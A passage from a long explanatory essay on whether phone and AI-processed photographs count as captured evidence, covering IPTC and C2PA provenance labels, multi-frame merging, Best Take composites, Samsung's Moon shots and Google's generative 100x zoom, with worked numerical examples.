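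IPTC doesn't define "generative" in the vocabulary, though. Read literally, the phrase "an AI model trained on captured content" in its definition of trainedAlgorithmicMedia includes an ordinary noise-reduction network, which also learns from photographs, and excludes a generator trained only on other generators' pictures. A generative model could be defined as one that draws a random sample from the pictures its training makes plausible, but that would exclude some sharpening networks that add convincing detail without using random numbers. Developers train these networks alongside a second network that learns to tell their output from real photographs, and the company that sells the finished tool largely decides whether to call it generative.

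A network that no one would call generative can still add texture that the sensor barely recorded. Suppose that a phone photographs a brick wall at night, and the software wants the true brightness at one point. From its training and from the bricks nearby, it expects about $\mu=120$, with a typical spread of $\sigma_x=10$. The sensor gives $y=180$, with a typical random error of $\sigma_n=30$. If both uncertainties follow the bell curve, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

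$$\hat{x}=w\,y+(1-w)\,\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_n^2}.$$

Here $w$ is 100/1,000, or 0.1, so the estimate is 126. A network trained to minimise that error will produce a value close to this estimate. Nine tenths of the weight goes to the prior, the software's built-in assumptions about how scenes usually look, and one tenth to the light that arrived. If a small pale chip had made that point of the wall 60 levels brighter, the picture would have been only about 6 levels brighter there. The viewer would see unbroken brickwork, much of it supplied by the training pictures. Yet if the phone ran this network while merging frames, the value would be computationalCapture, and if the owner pressed a "denoise" button later, it would be algorithmicallyEnhanced.

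At the other extreme, suppose someone uses a generative tool to remove a speck of dust from a clear sky. The tool fills a few dozen pixels with the surrounding blue, and nobody comparing the two versions at normal size would notice. The value is compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, the same as if the tool had removed a person. Removing the person with a clone brush, which copies pixels from one part of a picture over another, would give the value humanEdits, as would lightening the shadows.

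Two of the labels overlap even for noise reduction, the most common kind of enhancement. In its user guide, IPTC gives the "denoise" feature in Google Photos as an example of algorithmicallyEnhanced, and adds that the feature "may or may not use Generative AI". But the definition of compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia includes "correction or enhancement using a Generative AI model". Two careful companies could therefore ship the same generative noise reducer and label its output differently, with only one of the labels indicating that AI generation was involved.

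### C2PA's white paper

C2PA's July 2026 white paper on synthetic and non-synthetic content does not settle such cases. Its advice begins with the "inception action", the first action in a record, which shows how the file came into existence. For a new picture, this is "created". For a picture that somebody is altering, it is "opened", followed by actions such as "edited" or "placed". If generative AI altered the picture, the software must give a source type for at least one of those actions or for an ingredient.

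Many files will have a chain of such records. When a person retouches a generated picture, C2PA advises the software to sign an "opened" action and then an edit with the value humanEdits. The newest record then has no value for generated content, so a viewer has to follow the link to the ingredient to find trainedAlgorithmicMedia. If the ingredient has no record of its own, the editing software may declare the ingredient's source type instead, but the viewer then has to trust whoever signed the edit.

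The paper has no worked example of a camera capture and mentions neither of IPTC's capture values, although C2PA announced it as covering non-synthetic content as well as AI-generated and AI-modified content. The only value it offers for non-synthetic material is humanEdits, for "content produced by a human", which is an odd description of a photograph straight from a camera. C2PA's technical specification has a closer example, the metadata of an imaginary camera called "Shooter S1", with the value digitalCapture and a digital zoom of 2.0. Neither document works through a phone photograph built from several frames or shows how much processing a capture can undergo before it needs another label.

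The paper's examples of AI enhancement are also inconsistent. In one, software opens an existing picture and enhances it with "Fabrikam AI", and the value is trainedAlgorithmicMedia. But a few pages earlier, C2PA defines that value as covering pictures created entirely by a trained model, without existing media as a primary input. In another example, software removes a tree with generative AI, and the value is compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia. The first example is defensible if the value describes only what the model added, not the whole picture. That reading also fits a third example, in which software places a generated picture into an existing one. But under that reading, the patch that replaced the tree should have been trainedAlgorithmicMedia too.

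The enhancement example is the more worrying of the two because its sample record combines the action "enhanced", which the specification defines as a non-editorial change such as sharpening or noise reduction, with the source type for a picture made wholly by AI. If a developer copied the record into a noise reducer, a website that reads only the source type could present a real photograph as a generated one. The specification uses "edited" for editorial changes, so somebody still has to decide which changes are editorial. IPTC had tried to avoid this kind of judgement, which used to involve deciding whether a change was minor.

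C2PA's other recent addition is the AI disclosure assertion, a separate part of the record that software can link to an action or an ingredient. It can contain the model's name, a web address or other identifier for the model, a scientific subject area and a level of human oversight. Google's *ai disclosure assertion.proto* (2026), a piece of code for handling these assertions, lists three levels of oversight: fully autonomous, prompt guided and human validated. Only the type of model is compulsory. Google's examples of types include ONNX, a general file format that can hold a noise reducer or an image generator, while one of C2PA's own samples gives the type as "diffusion". A viewer can learn from the assertion which model was involved, and perhaps look it up, but the assertion has no field for how far the result depends on what the sensor recorded.

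A viewer may learn more from the inputs, which C2PA lets software record as a special kind of ingredient. A generated picture's record can include the prompt, the random seed, the number of steps and any reference pictures. If the generator started from a real photograph, a viewer could find that out from these entries. The entries are voluntary, and C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information, so many companies will probably leave them out.

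### A tree removed from a photograph

C2PA's example of the missing tree shows how much a record can preserve. Suppose a woman photographs her house with a camera that signs its pictures and records a "created" action with the value digitalCapture. She then opens the picture in a program that C2PA calls ExampleGenAI Studio. The program starts a new record with a link to the original as an ingredient and an "opened" action timed at 10:00:00 on 1 April 2025. Ninety seconds later, the program adds an "edited" action with the value compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia.

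The edit has a region of interest attached, which is C2PA's term for a marked part of a file. In a picture, the region can be a rectangle, a circle or a polygon, measured in pixels or percentages. This one is a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, starting 320 pixels from the left and 85 from the top. On a 12-megapixel photograph, that is a little over 1% of the area. According to a description in the record, the program used generative AI to remove unwanted content, a tree in the background. The program signs the whole record, and a checking tool can then draw the rectangle over the picture.

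From this a viewer can learn where the change was made, which program made it and when, according to that program's clock, which C2PA classes as untrusted. She can't recover the tree, and she knows it was a tree only from the description, which is optional free text. Another C2PA sample, for a video in which somebody altered a man's eyes, has the description "made sure he looks like he was sleeping during the entire meeting". Few people who made that edit would write it down. The signature would be just as valid if the description were missing, or if the user had typed "tree" after removing a neighbour.

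The ingredient gives better evidence. If the camera put a thumbnail in its record and the program kept that record, the viewer can see a small version of the scene before the edit. If the photographer publishes the original file, the viewer can check it against the camera's record and compare it with the edited picture. Without the thumbnail or the original, the record can't show what was there. Even the original wouldn't show what stood behind the tree, because the camera never recorded it. The model generated what appears there in the edited picture.

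She also shouldn't assume that everything outside the rectangle is untouched. The signer can use the specification's allActionsIncluded field to state that the listed actions were the only ones. If the field is absent, as it is in the tree example, C2PA allows viewers to assume there were others. The software may also leave out the region, since some editing tools don't work within clear boundaries.

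Rectangles can also end up in the wrong place. If somebody trims 200 pixels from the left of a picture, a rectangle whose left edge was at 320 has to move to 120. C2PA modelled its shapes on IPTC's format for image regions, and IPTC warns that cropping, resizing or rotating a picture can leave such regions around the wrong thing or outside the frame. When it released the format, IPTC knew of no software that solved this. Percentages stay correct after resizing, though not after cropping, so C2PA prefers them for pictures that are likely to be rescaled. The same problem arises when a viewer recovers a stripped record through a watermark, because the coordinates refer to the original file and the viewer may be looking at a smaller copy on a website.

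Regions are still the part of the standard closest to the difference test, which has to be applied detail by detail. The picture can be good evidence about the front door and no evidence about the garden behind the house, and a rectangle can mark the boundary. Rectangles work less well when captured and invented features occupy the same place. If software colours an old black-and-white photograph, the shapes still depend on the scene and the colours may not, but the only accurate region would be the whole picture.

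### Five images classified

The table below applies the vocabulary and the four tests to five pictures, assuming the signer chose the correct value for each. The pictures include the night-time wall, the dusty sky and a version of the garden picture in which the photographer removed the tree with a clone brush.

| Picture | IPTC value | Light | Difference | Belief | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
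| Street at noon, one exposure | digitalCapture | Passes | Passes for detail the lens resolved | Passes | Passes |
| Brick wall at night, later cleaned by a non-generative network | algorithmicallyEnhanced | Passes in part | Weak for fine texture | Passes | Passes |
| Sky, dust speck removed by a generative tool | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Passes except at the speck | Passes except at the speck | Passes except at the speck | Passes except at the speck |
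| Garden, tree removed with a clone brush | humanEdits | Passes | Fails where the tree stood | Fails where the tree stood | Fails where the tree stood |
| Street made from a text prompt | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The vocabulary and the tests classify the first and last pictures the same way. The generated street fails the belief test because any resemblance to a real street depends on what the user believed when she wrote the prompt. It fails the likeness test because the picture is made from a description in words, so a user who asks for a crane beside a river may get a bird when she meant a machine.

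They disagree about the sky and the garden. A picture editor who rejected everything with a generative value would reject the sky picture, which is reliable evidence about everything except a few dozen pixels, and might print the garden picture, which shows a lawn where there was a tree. The garden picture passes the light test because the clone brush copied grass from elsewhere in the same photograph, so light from the scene supplied every pixel. The vocabulary roughly distinguishes material that came from a camera from material that came from a generator, but it doesn't show whether the material is still where the camera recorded it. The editor could do better by also reading the actions and regions, which would show that only a tiny patch of the sky picture was marked, provided that the software had recorded one.

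The wall is a harder case, because reading further into the record wouldn't help much. The record for the cleaned picture might list an "enhanced" action but no region, so the editor couldn't tell that the mortar lines came mostly from other walls. That hardly matters for a portrait of the street, but it could decide an insurance claim that depends on whether the wall was already cracked on the night of the photograph.

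## The ordinary phone photograph, merged from many frames

The software that cleaned up the night-time brick wall had one noisy reading for each point, so it relied mostly on assumptions about bricks. Phones can usually do better, because the camera app combines several exposures, called frames, into one picture each time someone presses the shutter button. Where nothing has moved, the software has several readings of the same point.

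Phone makers merge frames because phone cameras are small. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) compares a phone sensor of about 5 by 4 millimetres with a full-size professional sensor of 36 by 24 millimetres. The phone's lens collects roughly a hundredth as much light, but the phone has about a hundred times as much computing power, which its makers use to compensate.

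*Computational Long Exposure Mobile Photography* (2023) gives a history of merging frames. In 2016 Hasinoff and colleagues described a camera that captures, aligns and merges bursts of underexposed frames. In 2019 Wronski and colleagues got finer detail from such bursts, and Liba and colleagues adapted the idea to very dark scenes. Google used the 2016 method, HDR+, in its Nexus and Pixel phones to merge two to eight frames. By late 2023 the Pixel 8 Pro was merging up to 15, according to a CNET article republished by BusinessGhana. *Project Indigo* (Levoy and Kainz, 2025) describes an experimental iPhone app from Adobe that merges up to 32.

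### From the shutter button to the file

Suppose a woman photographs her two sons on a sofa at dusk, with a lamp beside them. The older boy sits still and the younger one waves. According to *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025), her phone may take more than a dozen steps to turn the light reaching its sensor into the picture on the screen.

While the camera app is open, the phone stores frames in a small block of memory, where each new frame replaces the oldest. When she presses the button, the software takes the frames already there and picks one from close to that instant as the reference frame. The app underexposes every frame because the lamp would otherwise saturate the sensor and come out as a white patch. This adds noise in the dark corner behind the sofa.

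Night modes generally start capturing frames after the button press and use longer exposures. Indigo's can record 32 one-second frames if the phone is on a tripod. Liba and colleagues' method sets the number and length of exposures based on how much motion it measures in the scene. Boone and Rathi (2026) say in *The Pixel 11 series* that Night Sight, Google's night mode, now captures up to four and a half times faster than on earlier Pixels, which gives subjects less time to move.

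Her hands shake slightly, so the frames don't line up. The software shifts parts of each frame to match the reference frame, correcting for both the phone's movement and movement within the scene. This is hard in the dark, where noise can hide the edges the software matches. If the software misplaces the waving hand, the finished picture may show a faint second hand beside the first, which engineers call a ghost.

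HDR+ guards against ghosts by merging the frames one small tile at a time. If a tile differs from its counterpart in the reference frame by no more than noise would explain, as on the sofa, the software averages the two. If the difference is much larger, as it is where the hand was, the software keeps the reference tile and largely ignores the other. In the finished photo, the sofa is therefore an average over the burst, while the hand comes mostly from a single frame.

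The software demosaics the image only after merging the frames, estimating the two missing colours at each point. To find the green value at a red-filtered point, it averages the green readings nearby. It gives more weight to the side where the red readings are similar, so that the edge of a striped cushion stays sharp. Delbracio and colleagues joke in a footnote that a naive customer may be shocked to learn that two thirds of the image is "made up". Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who has studied the authenticity of photographs for decades, makes the same point seriously in the BusinessGhana article.

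Newer sensors make the estimate harder. Some have their filters in blocks of sixteen points of one colour, which leaves wider gaps between green blocks. In *LatentBurst*, Baek, Duong and colleagues (2026) propose a single neural network for such sensors that demosaics, removes noise, merges frames and enlarges the picture together. If phones work this way, a provenance record can't list those operations as separate steps.

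Noise reduction often averages patches that look alike, on the assumption that what they share belongs to the scene and the rest is noise. A faint scratch on the arm of a sofa may disappear because it looks like noise.

The software then applies tone mapping, which sets how bright each part of the picture will look. The merged data has far more levels of brightness than the 256 per colour in an ordinary file, so the software darkens the lamp and brightens the shadows, often by different amounts in different places. Levoy and Kainz show two people at a window with a sunlit cliff outside. After strong tone mapping, the highlights on the man's jeans are as bright as the sunlit grass, which they weren't in reality.

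This can mislead people even when every detail is genuine. Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian on an unlit road and says he couldn't see the pedestrian. If an investigator photographs the road from the driver's seat in a night mode, everything may be clearly visible in the picture. Its shapes would be accurate, but it would be poor evidence of what the driver could see. Levoy and Kainz took one of their sample pictures in a room so dark, they say, that you couldn't find your keys if you dropped them.

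The phone then adjusts the colours, exaggerates the contrast at edges to make them look sharper, and compresses the file by discarding fine variation that people rarely notice. Some colour choices are commercial. Delbracio and colleagues report that manufacturers may sell the same camera with different colour settings in different regions, often slightly more vivid in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Other adjustments depend on what the software recognises. Qualcomm's late-2023 phone chip could distinguish 12 categories, including skin, hair and sky, and the company's Judd Heape said one use was to make grass greener. A lawn yellowed by drought might then look healthier in the picture than it was.

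### How merging changes the weights

For the brick wall, the prior had a variance of 100 and the noise in one frame a variance of 900. (Variance is the square of the typical spread, so these are the 10 and the 30 of the earlier example.) Averaging $n$ frames divides the noise variance by $n$, so the weight on the measurement becomes

$$w=\frac{100}{100+900/n}=\frac{n}{n+9}.$$

The last column of the table returns to the small pale chip in the wall.

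| Frames merged | Typical noise | Weight on the measurement | How much of the chip's 60 levels appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.8 | 48 |

With thirty-six frames, four fifths of the estimate comes from this wall, and a viewer can see the chip. At the same noise level, the eight frames of HDR+ would give a weight of 0.47 and Indigo's 32 would give 0.78. So a picture that software merges from dozens of exposures can be tied more closely to the scene than a picture from one exposure. The improvement comes from collecting more light, so a single exposure 36 times as long would have done at least as well if the phone had stayed perfectly still and nothing had been bright enough to saturate the sensor.

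Levoy and Kainz say that merging more frames lets their app smooth less and keep more natural texture. They are promoting their own product, but a robotics test supports them. *Burst Imaging for Light-Constrained Structure-From-Motion* (2021) used pictures taken in low light to work out the shape of a scene and the camera's path. Merged frames gave more accurate paths and fewer false landmarks than unmerged ones. This is better evidence than a picture that looks good, because texture that only looked right wouldn't line up from one viewpoint to the next.

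Merging can also replace estimated colors with measured ones. Because of hand shake, a point in the scene that fell under a red filter in one frame may fall under a green filter in the next. *Deep Burst Super-Resolution* (2021) makes a similar point about enlarging pictures. Software that enlarges a single picture must take the extra detail from what it learned in training, whereas a burst of slightly shifted frames contains more information about the scene.

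The figures in the table assume that the scene is still, the frames line up perfectly and the noise is independent from frame to frame. But some noise comes from small sensor faults that repeat in every frame, and according to the robotics paper, this fixed pattern can easily become the main source of noise in low light. Suppose that it accounts for 100 of the noise variance of 900, and that the phone is on a tripod, so the pattern always falls on the same bricks. Thirty-six frames then reduce the noise variance only to $100+800/36$, or about 122, so the weight is 0.45 instead of 0.8, and no number of frames could raise it above 0.5.

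Movement is the more common problem. Where the younger boy waves, the software falls back on the reference frame. If the wall's figures applied to the sofa picture and the phone merged nine frames, the weight would be 0.5 for the cushions and close to 0.1 for the hand. Someone who later wants to know whether the boy was holding anything would have to rely on the part of the picture with the least evidence. A single source value for the whole file can't show this, but a phone could save a small map of how many frames contributed to each tile.

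### Faces from different moments

Group-photo features make use of differences between frames, whereas HDR+ uses the other frames where they agree with the reference frame. Google launched Best Take with the Pixel 8 in October 2023, for people who take several group photographs within a few seconds. *How Best Take makes your group photos better* (Onyeukwu, 2024) explains that AI models use timestamps, head poses and expressions to suggest a face for each person, which the user can change. The software then blends the chosen faces into one picture and fixes errors in the background, partly with technology adapted from Magic Eraser, Google's tool for removing unwanted things from photographs.

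Suppose the older boy smiled and stopped, and the younger boy smiled a second later. Best Take can show them both smiling. Light from the scene supplied both faces, so the faces pass the light test. But each face shows only that the boy smiled at some point in the burst. The picture appears to show them smiling together, and it could have looked exactly the same whether or not they did. It fails the difference test on how the boys looked at the same time, which is much of what a group photograph is meant to show.

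Lillian Chen, a product manager at Google Photos, defends the feature by saying that pictures taken in quick succession show "essentially the same moment". That seems right for a family album, since nobody will be misled about who was there or what sort of evening it was. In other settings a few seconds matter a great deal, as they did in the two Basra photographs that Brian Walski merged.

Add Me, which came with the Pixel 9 in 2024, adds the photographer to a group picture. The photographer takes a shot of the group, changes places with someone in it, and has the phone blend the two shots. Domus' *What is a photograph in the age of AI, according to Google* (2024) quotes Google's Michael Specht, who used it on a glacier in Iceland, where his family was alone and he would otherwise have needed a tripod and a timer. His picture accurately shows who was on the glacier, but the same method could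 show two politicians who refuse to meet standing side by side, if each stood in the right spot for a minute.

Google at first left this kind of merging to the user. Isaac Reynolds, who leads its work on the Pixel camera, said in 2023 that the company wanted people to be "in control of AI like this". On the Pixel 10, less than two years later, a version called Auto Best Take starts when the phone detects a group. According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, it looks through up to 150 frames and, if none is perfect, automatically blends frames into one picture. The user may not know whether her photo is one of those frames or a blend. Google's online shop says the feature merges "the best expressions of the moment", which is a little misleading when the expressions come from different moments.

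Choosing one frame does less harm than blending several. Magic Capture, a Pixel 11 feature, typically analyses almost 400 frames to find what Google calls a great smile or a genuine laugh. As long as the phone doesn't blend frames, everything in the chosen picture happened at once. But an album of pictures chosen this way would still give a poor idea of how much of the evening the boys spent smiling.

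In October 2024, Fisher announced in *More transparency for AI edits in Google Photos* that Google would use IPTC metadata to mark Best Take and Add Me pictures as combining elements of different photographs by non-generative means. A viewer who opens the details in Google Photos sees "Composite of captured elements", IPTC's name for compositeCapture. Li (2024) explains the phrase in *Google Photos will label images edited by AI* by saying that such pictures "don't capture a real moment".

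The vocabulary applies less clearly when the camera does the blending by itself. The definition of computationalCapture in IPTC's *Multi-frame computational capture sampled from real life* (2024) fits HDR+, but it also fits Auto Best Take, since both merge frames automatically. Lynch and Hanna say that the Pixel's camera app attaches the appropriate description for each capture mode, so it could use compositeCapture whenever it has swapped a face. Under the current definitions, though, another manufacturer wouldn't have to do the same. IPTC could fix this by limiting computationalCapture to merges that show the scene as it was in one reference frame.

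### Photography or synthesis

The Pixel 10 uses computationalCapture for ordinary photographs too, as IPTC (2025) reported at the phone's launch. In *C2PA Investigations*, Bray examined the phone's files and found the same value wherever no generative AI was involved. He also noted that the record is "Not optional!" Few people will see the value. Google says its Photos app displays "Media captured with a camera" for a default Pixel 10 picture, which doesn't mention any merging.

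IPTC considers a phone photograph merged from many frames "very different" from one that AI created, or edited on a person's instructions. There is a good case for this distinction, because film also adds up light for as long as the shutter is open, and a phone that merges short exposures adds up light from the same scene. There is also no unprocessed original to use instead. Some camera apps advertise "zero-process" photographs, but Levoy and Kainz point out that even these need colour correction and demosaicing before anyone can recognise what they show.

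The sensor doesn't measure two thirds of the colour values in a phone photograph, but the estimates that fill them in depend on the scene. If the cushion had been green instead of red, the estimated values would have changed along with the measured ones. Some people think these estimates make phone photographs synthetic, but by that argument almost every digital colour photograph is synthetic, including those from professional cameras. The article on BusinessGhana adds that a merged photograph is "already a composite of multiple moments". The same is true of any long exposure, and HDR+ at least tries to take whatever moved from a single frame.

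*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues at the University of Toronto and Samsung, 2026) makes a stronger argument that people can no longer assume a picture straight from a camera is authentic. According to the paper, the early stages of a phone's processing try to recover what the sensor recorded. Later stages, such as low-light enhancement, increasingly use networks trained to produce convincing pictures, and these can invent content. Masud and colleagues accept that most of the invented content, such as crisper edges and texture, is harmless. But in one of their low-light examples the enhancement made a QR code unreadable, and in another it turned the letter "i" into an "l".

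The brick wall shows why the training matters. A network trained for accuracy gives the average of the plausible values, which was 126 in the one-frame case, so the wall comes out rather smooth. A network trained for realism has to give the wall as much texture as real walls have, so in effect it picks one of the plausible values at random. This doubles the expected squared error from 90 to 180, which is worse than the 100 from ignoring the sensor and painting the whole wall at 120. With 36 frames, the plausible values lie much closer together and the random pick's error falls to 40, so merging also limits how much a generative finishing step can invent.

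The examples from Masud and colleagues don't show how often phones make such mistakes. Outsiders can rarely obtain the intermediate images from a phone's processor, so the researchers ran published models on public test pictures. The only diffusion model Google announced for the Pixel 10's camera is for long-range zoom on the Pro models, so an ordinary photograph of the sofa wouldn't go through it. The changed letter is still a useful warning. It passes the likeness test, since anyone might mistake an "i" for an "l" in bad light. But someone squinting at a dim label knows she may have misread it, whereas the enhanced picture shows a crisp "l".

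An ordinary merged photograph of a still scene is a captured image by any reasonable test, and in poor light it is often better evidence than a single exposure. A picture editor who always preferred digitalCapture to computationalCapture would sometimes choose the picture that depends more on the software's assumptions. If she receives the sofa photograph labelled computationalCapture, she can rely on it for the lamp, the cushions and the presence of both boys. She would want to see the reference frame before relying on the photograph for what was in the younger boy's hand. She would also need to know that the phone hadn't swapped a face before writing a caption about the two of them laughing together.

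## Zoom and Moon photographs with detail the sensor did not record

When someone zooms in on a distant object, its light lands on a tiny patch of the sensor, and software has to turn that patch into a full picture. Samsung's phones did this for the Moon by adding detail the sensor didn't record, and Google's more expensive Pixels now add such detail to almost everything except people.

### The blurred Moon

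Samsung launched a 100x zoom called Space Zoom in 2020, and by the time of the Galaxy S23 Ultra in 2023, its Moon pictures looked too good for such a small camera. *A Noise Free Moon* (Treccani, 2024) describes an advertisement that showed a sharp, highly detailed photo of the Moon taken with the phone, followed by the words "epic nights are coming". Sceptics had already tested Samsung's Moon processing in 2021. According to TechHQ's *Another moon conspiracy*, they photographed a garlic clove and a table tennis ball, and neither triggered it, but this showed only that the software could distinguish those objects from the Moon.

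In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested a Samsung Galaxy phone on an image that its software would recognize as the Moon. According to MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023), the tester downloaded a sharp picture of the Moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels, clipped the highlights and blurred it. The tester then displayed it on a monitor and photographed it from a distance with the phone. The phone's picture had far more detail, including craters, than the one on the monitor.

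Blurring alone would have made a weaker test, because good software can sometimes recover a little of the blurred detail. Shrinking the picture is harder to undo. If the Moon filled the frame, each pixel covered about 20 kilometres of its surface. Clipping turns every area above a certain brightness pure white, which permanently erases the differences between those areas. Merging a burst of frames couldn't recover the lost detail either. Tom's Guide's *Samsung responds to fake moon photo accusations* quotes the tester's explanation that "all the frames contain the same amount of detail".

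The test was therefore a direct experiment on counterfactual dependence. The lens faced a smooth disc, so a picture that took its fine detail from the disc would have been smooth too. The picture showed craters, which must have come from somewhere else.

Two follow-up tests narrowed down where the added detail came from. In one, the tester put two blurred moons side by side, one full and one half, and the phone sharpened only the full one. HotHardware's *Are Samsung's Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?* points out that software that only enhanced detail should have enhanced both. Both moons were in the same shot, so the lens, the light and the ordinary processing can't explain the difference. The software had evidently recognised only one disc as the Moon. HotHardware concludes that the phone laid a stored picture over the disc, but the test doesn't establish that, since any processing that starts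 with recognition would behave the same way. In the other test, the tester pasted a small grey square onto the blurred Moon, and the phone added lunar detail to the square too, according to Android Authority's *Daily Authority* (2023).

Others had trouble repeating the main test. Tom's Guide got only "a fuzzy mess". Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* reports that the writer and more than half a dozen colleagues started from the same original picture, but their moons stayed blurred. They may have blurred the picture by a different amount, used a different version of the camera software or tested in a brighter room. Tom's Guide also wondered whether Samsung had switched the processing off in response to the controversy. These failures are a good reason to doubt that the effect worked reliably, but a weaker reason to doubt that it worked at all, because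 Samsung more or less conceded that it did.

### Samsung's explanation

Samsung (2023) published an account of the process a few days later. A feature called Scene Optimizer, which users can turn off, detects the Moon with a model trained on pictures of it as seen from Earth, from full to crescent. It doesn't recognise the Moon behind clouds or from the far side. The phone then adjusts the brightness, which can make an early evening sky darker than it really was. At 25x zoom or higher, it takes more than ten frames and merges them. A "detail enhancement engine" then removes the remaining noise and enhances the details further. Samsung also promises to reduce "potential confusion" between photographing the real Moon and photographing a picture of it, which suggests that its phones had not always distinguished the two.

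The explanation is vague about the step that matters. The Verge found a little more in Samsung's flow chart, which identifies the engine as a convolutional neural network and shows its output being compared with a "Reference with high resolution". Developers usually train sharpening networks with this kind of comparison. They give the network a blurred picture, compare its output with a sharp version and adjust the network to reduce the difference. A network trained on enough sharp pictures of the Moon will learn where the craters go.

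Samsung also told PetaPixel that the phone "does not apply any image overlaying" (*Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI*, 2023). Even if that is true, the craters in the picture may not come from light recorded that night. A network can hold the pattern of craters in its internal settings, without storing a photograph of the Moon, and redraw it to match the brightness and tilt of the disc in the frame. The result would look more natural than a pasted picture. Samsung kept the feature, and its support page, updated in April 2024, gives essentially the same account, including the promise about confusion.

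### Whether a new crater would appear

Defenders of the pictures could reply that the craters are real and in the right places, and that the detail depends on the Moon. If the crater Tycho had never formed, none of the training pictures would have shown it, and the phone wouldn't draw it. Light from Tycho reached other people's cameras, their pictures went into the training data, and the training shaped the network. This causal chain runs from the Moon to the picture without passing through the photographer's beliefs.

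However, the network can only add detail it learned from photographs taken before its training ended. Suppose an asteroid made a new crater 20 kilometres wide last night. A phone's telephoto camera has a lens opening roughly 5 millimetres across, which can barely separate points on the Moon less than 50 kilometres apart, so the crater would leave almost no trace in the sensor's data. The network would draw the old surface in its place, in crisp detail. If the impact left a dark scar 300 kilometres wide, the sensor would record it, and the result would depend on how much weight the network gives the sensor's data when it conflicts with what the network learned in training. The closest test of this so far used the grey square, which the phone covered with lunar detail.

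The court artist from the earlier example could do something similar if she sat too far back to see the defendant's face. She might fill in a scar on his cheek that she remembers from newspaper photographs. The scar is real, and her drawing of it depends on his face by way of those photographs. But the lawyers couldn't use the drawing to find out whether he had a bandage on his cheek that morning.

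Such a Moon picture is reliable by Abell's measure, in the way an atlas is, because an asteroid would have to hit the Moon to make the craters wrong. The craters pass the belief test. They also do fairly well on the likeness test, because the phone's software identified a picture of the Moon as the Moon but did not identify a garlic clove as the Moon. They fail the light test, and they fail the difference test for anything that has changed since training. The Moon's phase, its position in the sky and a branch in front of it can all still come from the sensor, though a person could look up the phase and position in an almanac, but not the branch.

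The Moon is also unusually easy for software to fill in with learned detail, because everyone on Earth photographs the same side of it. PetaPixel reported a second complaint from the same week: a Samsung user zoomed in on a distant building, and its windows came out looking like Chinese or Korean characters. A picture of the same building in brighter light had fewer of these shapes. Nobody could establish which camera modes were on, so the case proves little about the cause, but it illustrates what can happen when software sharpens a particular object whose appearance it hasn't learned.

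### Google's generative zoom

Google began with an editing tool. Zoom Enhance, which reached Pixel phones in 2024, sharpens a photograph after the user has taken it, and 9to5Google reports a Google researcher's description of it as the first image-to-image diffusion model designed to run entirely on a phone. In August 2025 Google moved the technique into the camera itself, with a feature on the Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL called Pro Res Zoom. (Google shortened the name to Pro Zoom in March 2026 without changing how it works, according to TechRepublic's *Google Simplifies Pixel 10 Pro’s 100x Zoom Branding With New Name* (2026).)

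Up to 30x, the phone uses an older method that merges a burst of slightly shifted frames. Above 30x, and up to 100x, it uses the diffusion model. Google thought it needed the model because the phone's telephoto camera magnifies only 5x, and higher zooms use only the middle of the sensor, so fewer of its 48 million light detectors contribute to the picture. The table assumes a single frame and a finished picture of 12 million pixels.

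| Zoom | Detectors in use | Finished pixels per detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 12 million | 1 |
| 30x | 1.3 million | 9 |
| 100x | 0.12 million | 100 |

Merging a burst of frames adds measurements, but it can't recover the finest detail, which the lens blurs away before the light reaches the sensor.

Google's zoom starts from the blurred crop, whereas an image generator starts from random noise and a prompt. The zoom uses a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed version of the picture. It is also a single-step model, according to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, so it makes one pass where an image generator typically makes a few dozen. Isaac Reynolds of the Pixel camera team told Johnson, in *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*, that early versions took about a minute and his team had cut this to four or five seconds. The phone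 saves the new version alongside the original.

The company acknowledges that the model takes the existing shapes and colours and fills in "details that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture on its own". The novelist John Scalzi, quoted in Six Colors' *When your camera’s zoom is an AI illustration* (2025), says the phone makes up "details that seem reasonable to assume are there".

If the phone detects a person, it leaves the person alone and enhances everything around them. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) shows why. The writer ran a different diffusion model eight times on one small, blurred face, with identical settings, and got eight slightly different people. Their eyes, eyebrows and hairlines varied although the input didn't, so those differences can't have come from the input. (A model that used the same random numbers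 every time would have returned the same face eight times, and the face would have been just as invented.)

The exclusion may not be complete. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* says the feature added "unprecedented detail" to a woman standing fairly close, while more distant faces looked painted. Google says it uses more traditional processing on people, which might account for both results. The exclusion also protects faces but not other details that can identify someone, such as a car's number plate or the name on a shopfront behind them.

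### Signs, jets and window panes

The first samples were poor. Android Authority's *The first Pixel 10 Pro Res Zoom samples show up online* (2025) collected pictures that a Reddit user had taken in a shop. The phone had turned the text on a video game display into shapes that didn't resemble the English alphabet. In CNET's 100x shot of a passenger jet, the wings were far too thin and the right engine wasn't attached to anything.

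Later tests were more favourable. The Tom's Guide reviewer photographed a dozen or so distant signs and found the large words clear every time, though some of the small ones were wrong. He also compared the Pixel's Moon with a view through his telescope and found that many of the craters looked convincing but weren't entirely accurate. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is way too good* (2025) includes a picture of a hotel in Phoenix. A stain on the hotel's wall, visible in the original, kept its shape and colour in the enhanced version. This is good evidence that the enhanced version depended on the original, since a model relying only on what hotels usually look like would have left the wall clean. In another of the writer's pictures, though, the model warped a Pepsi logo that had been roughly right in the original.

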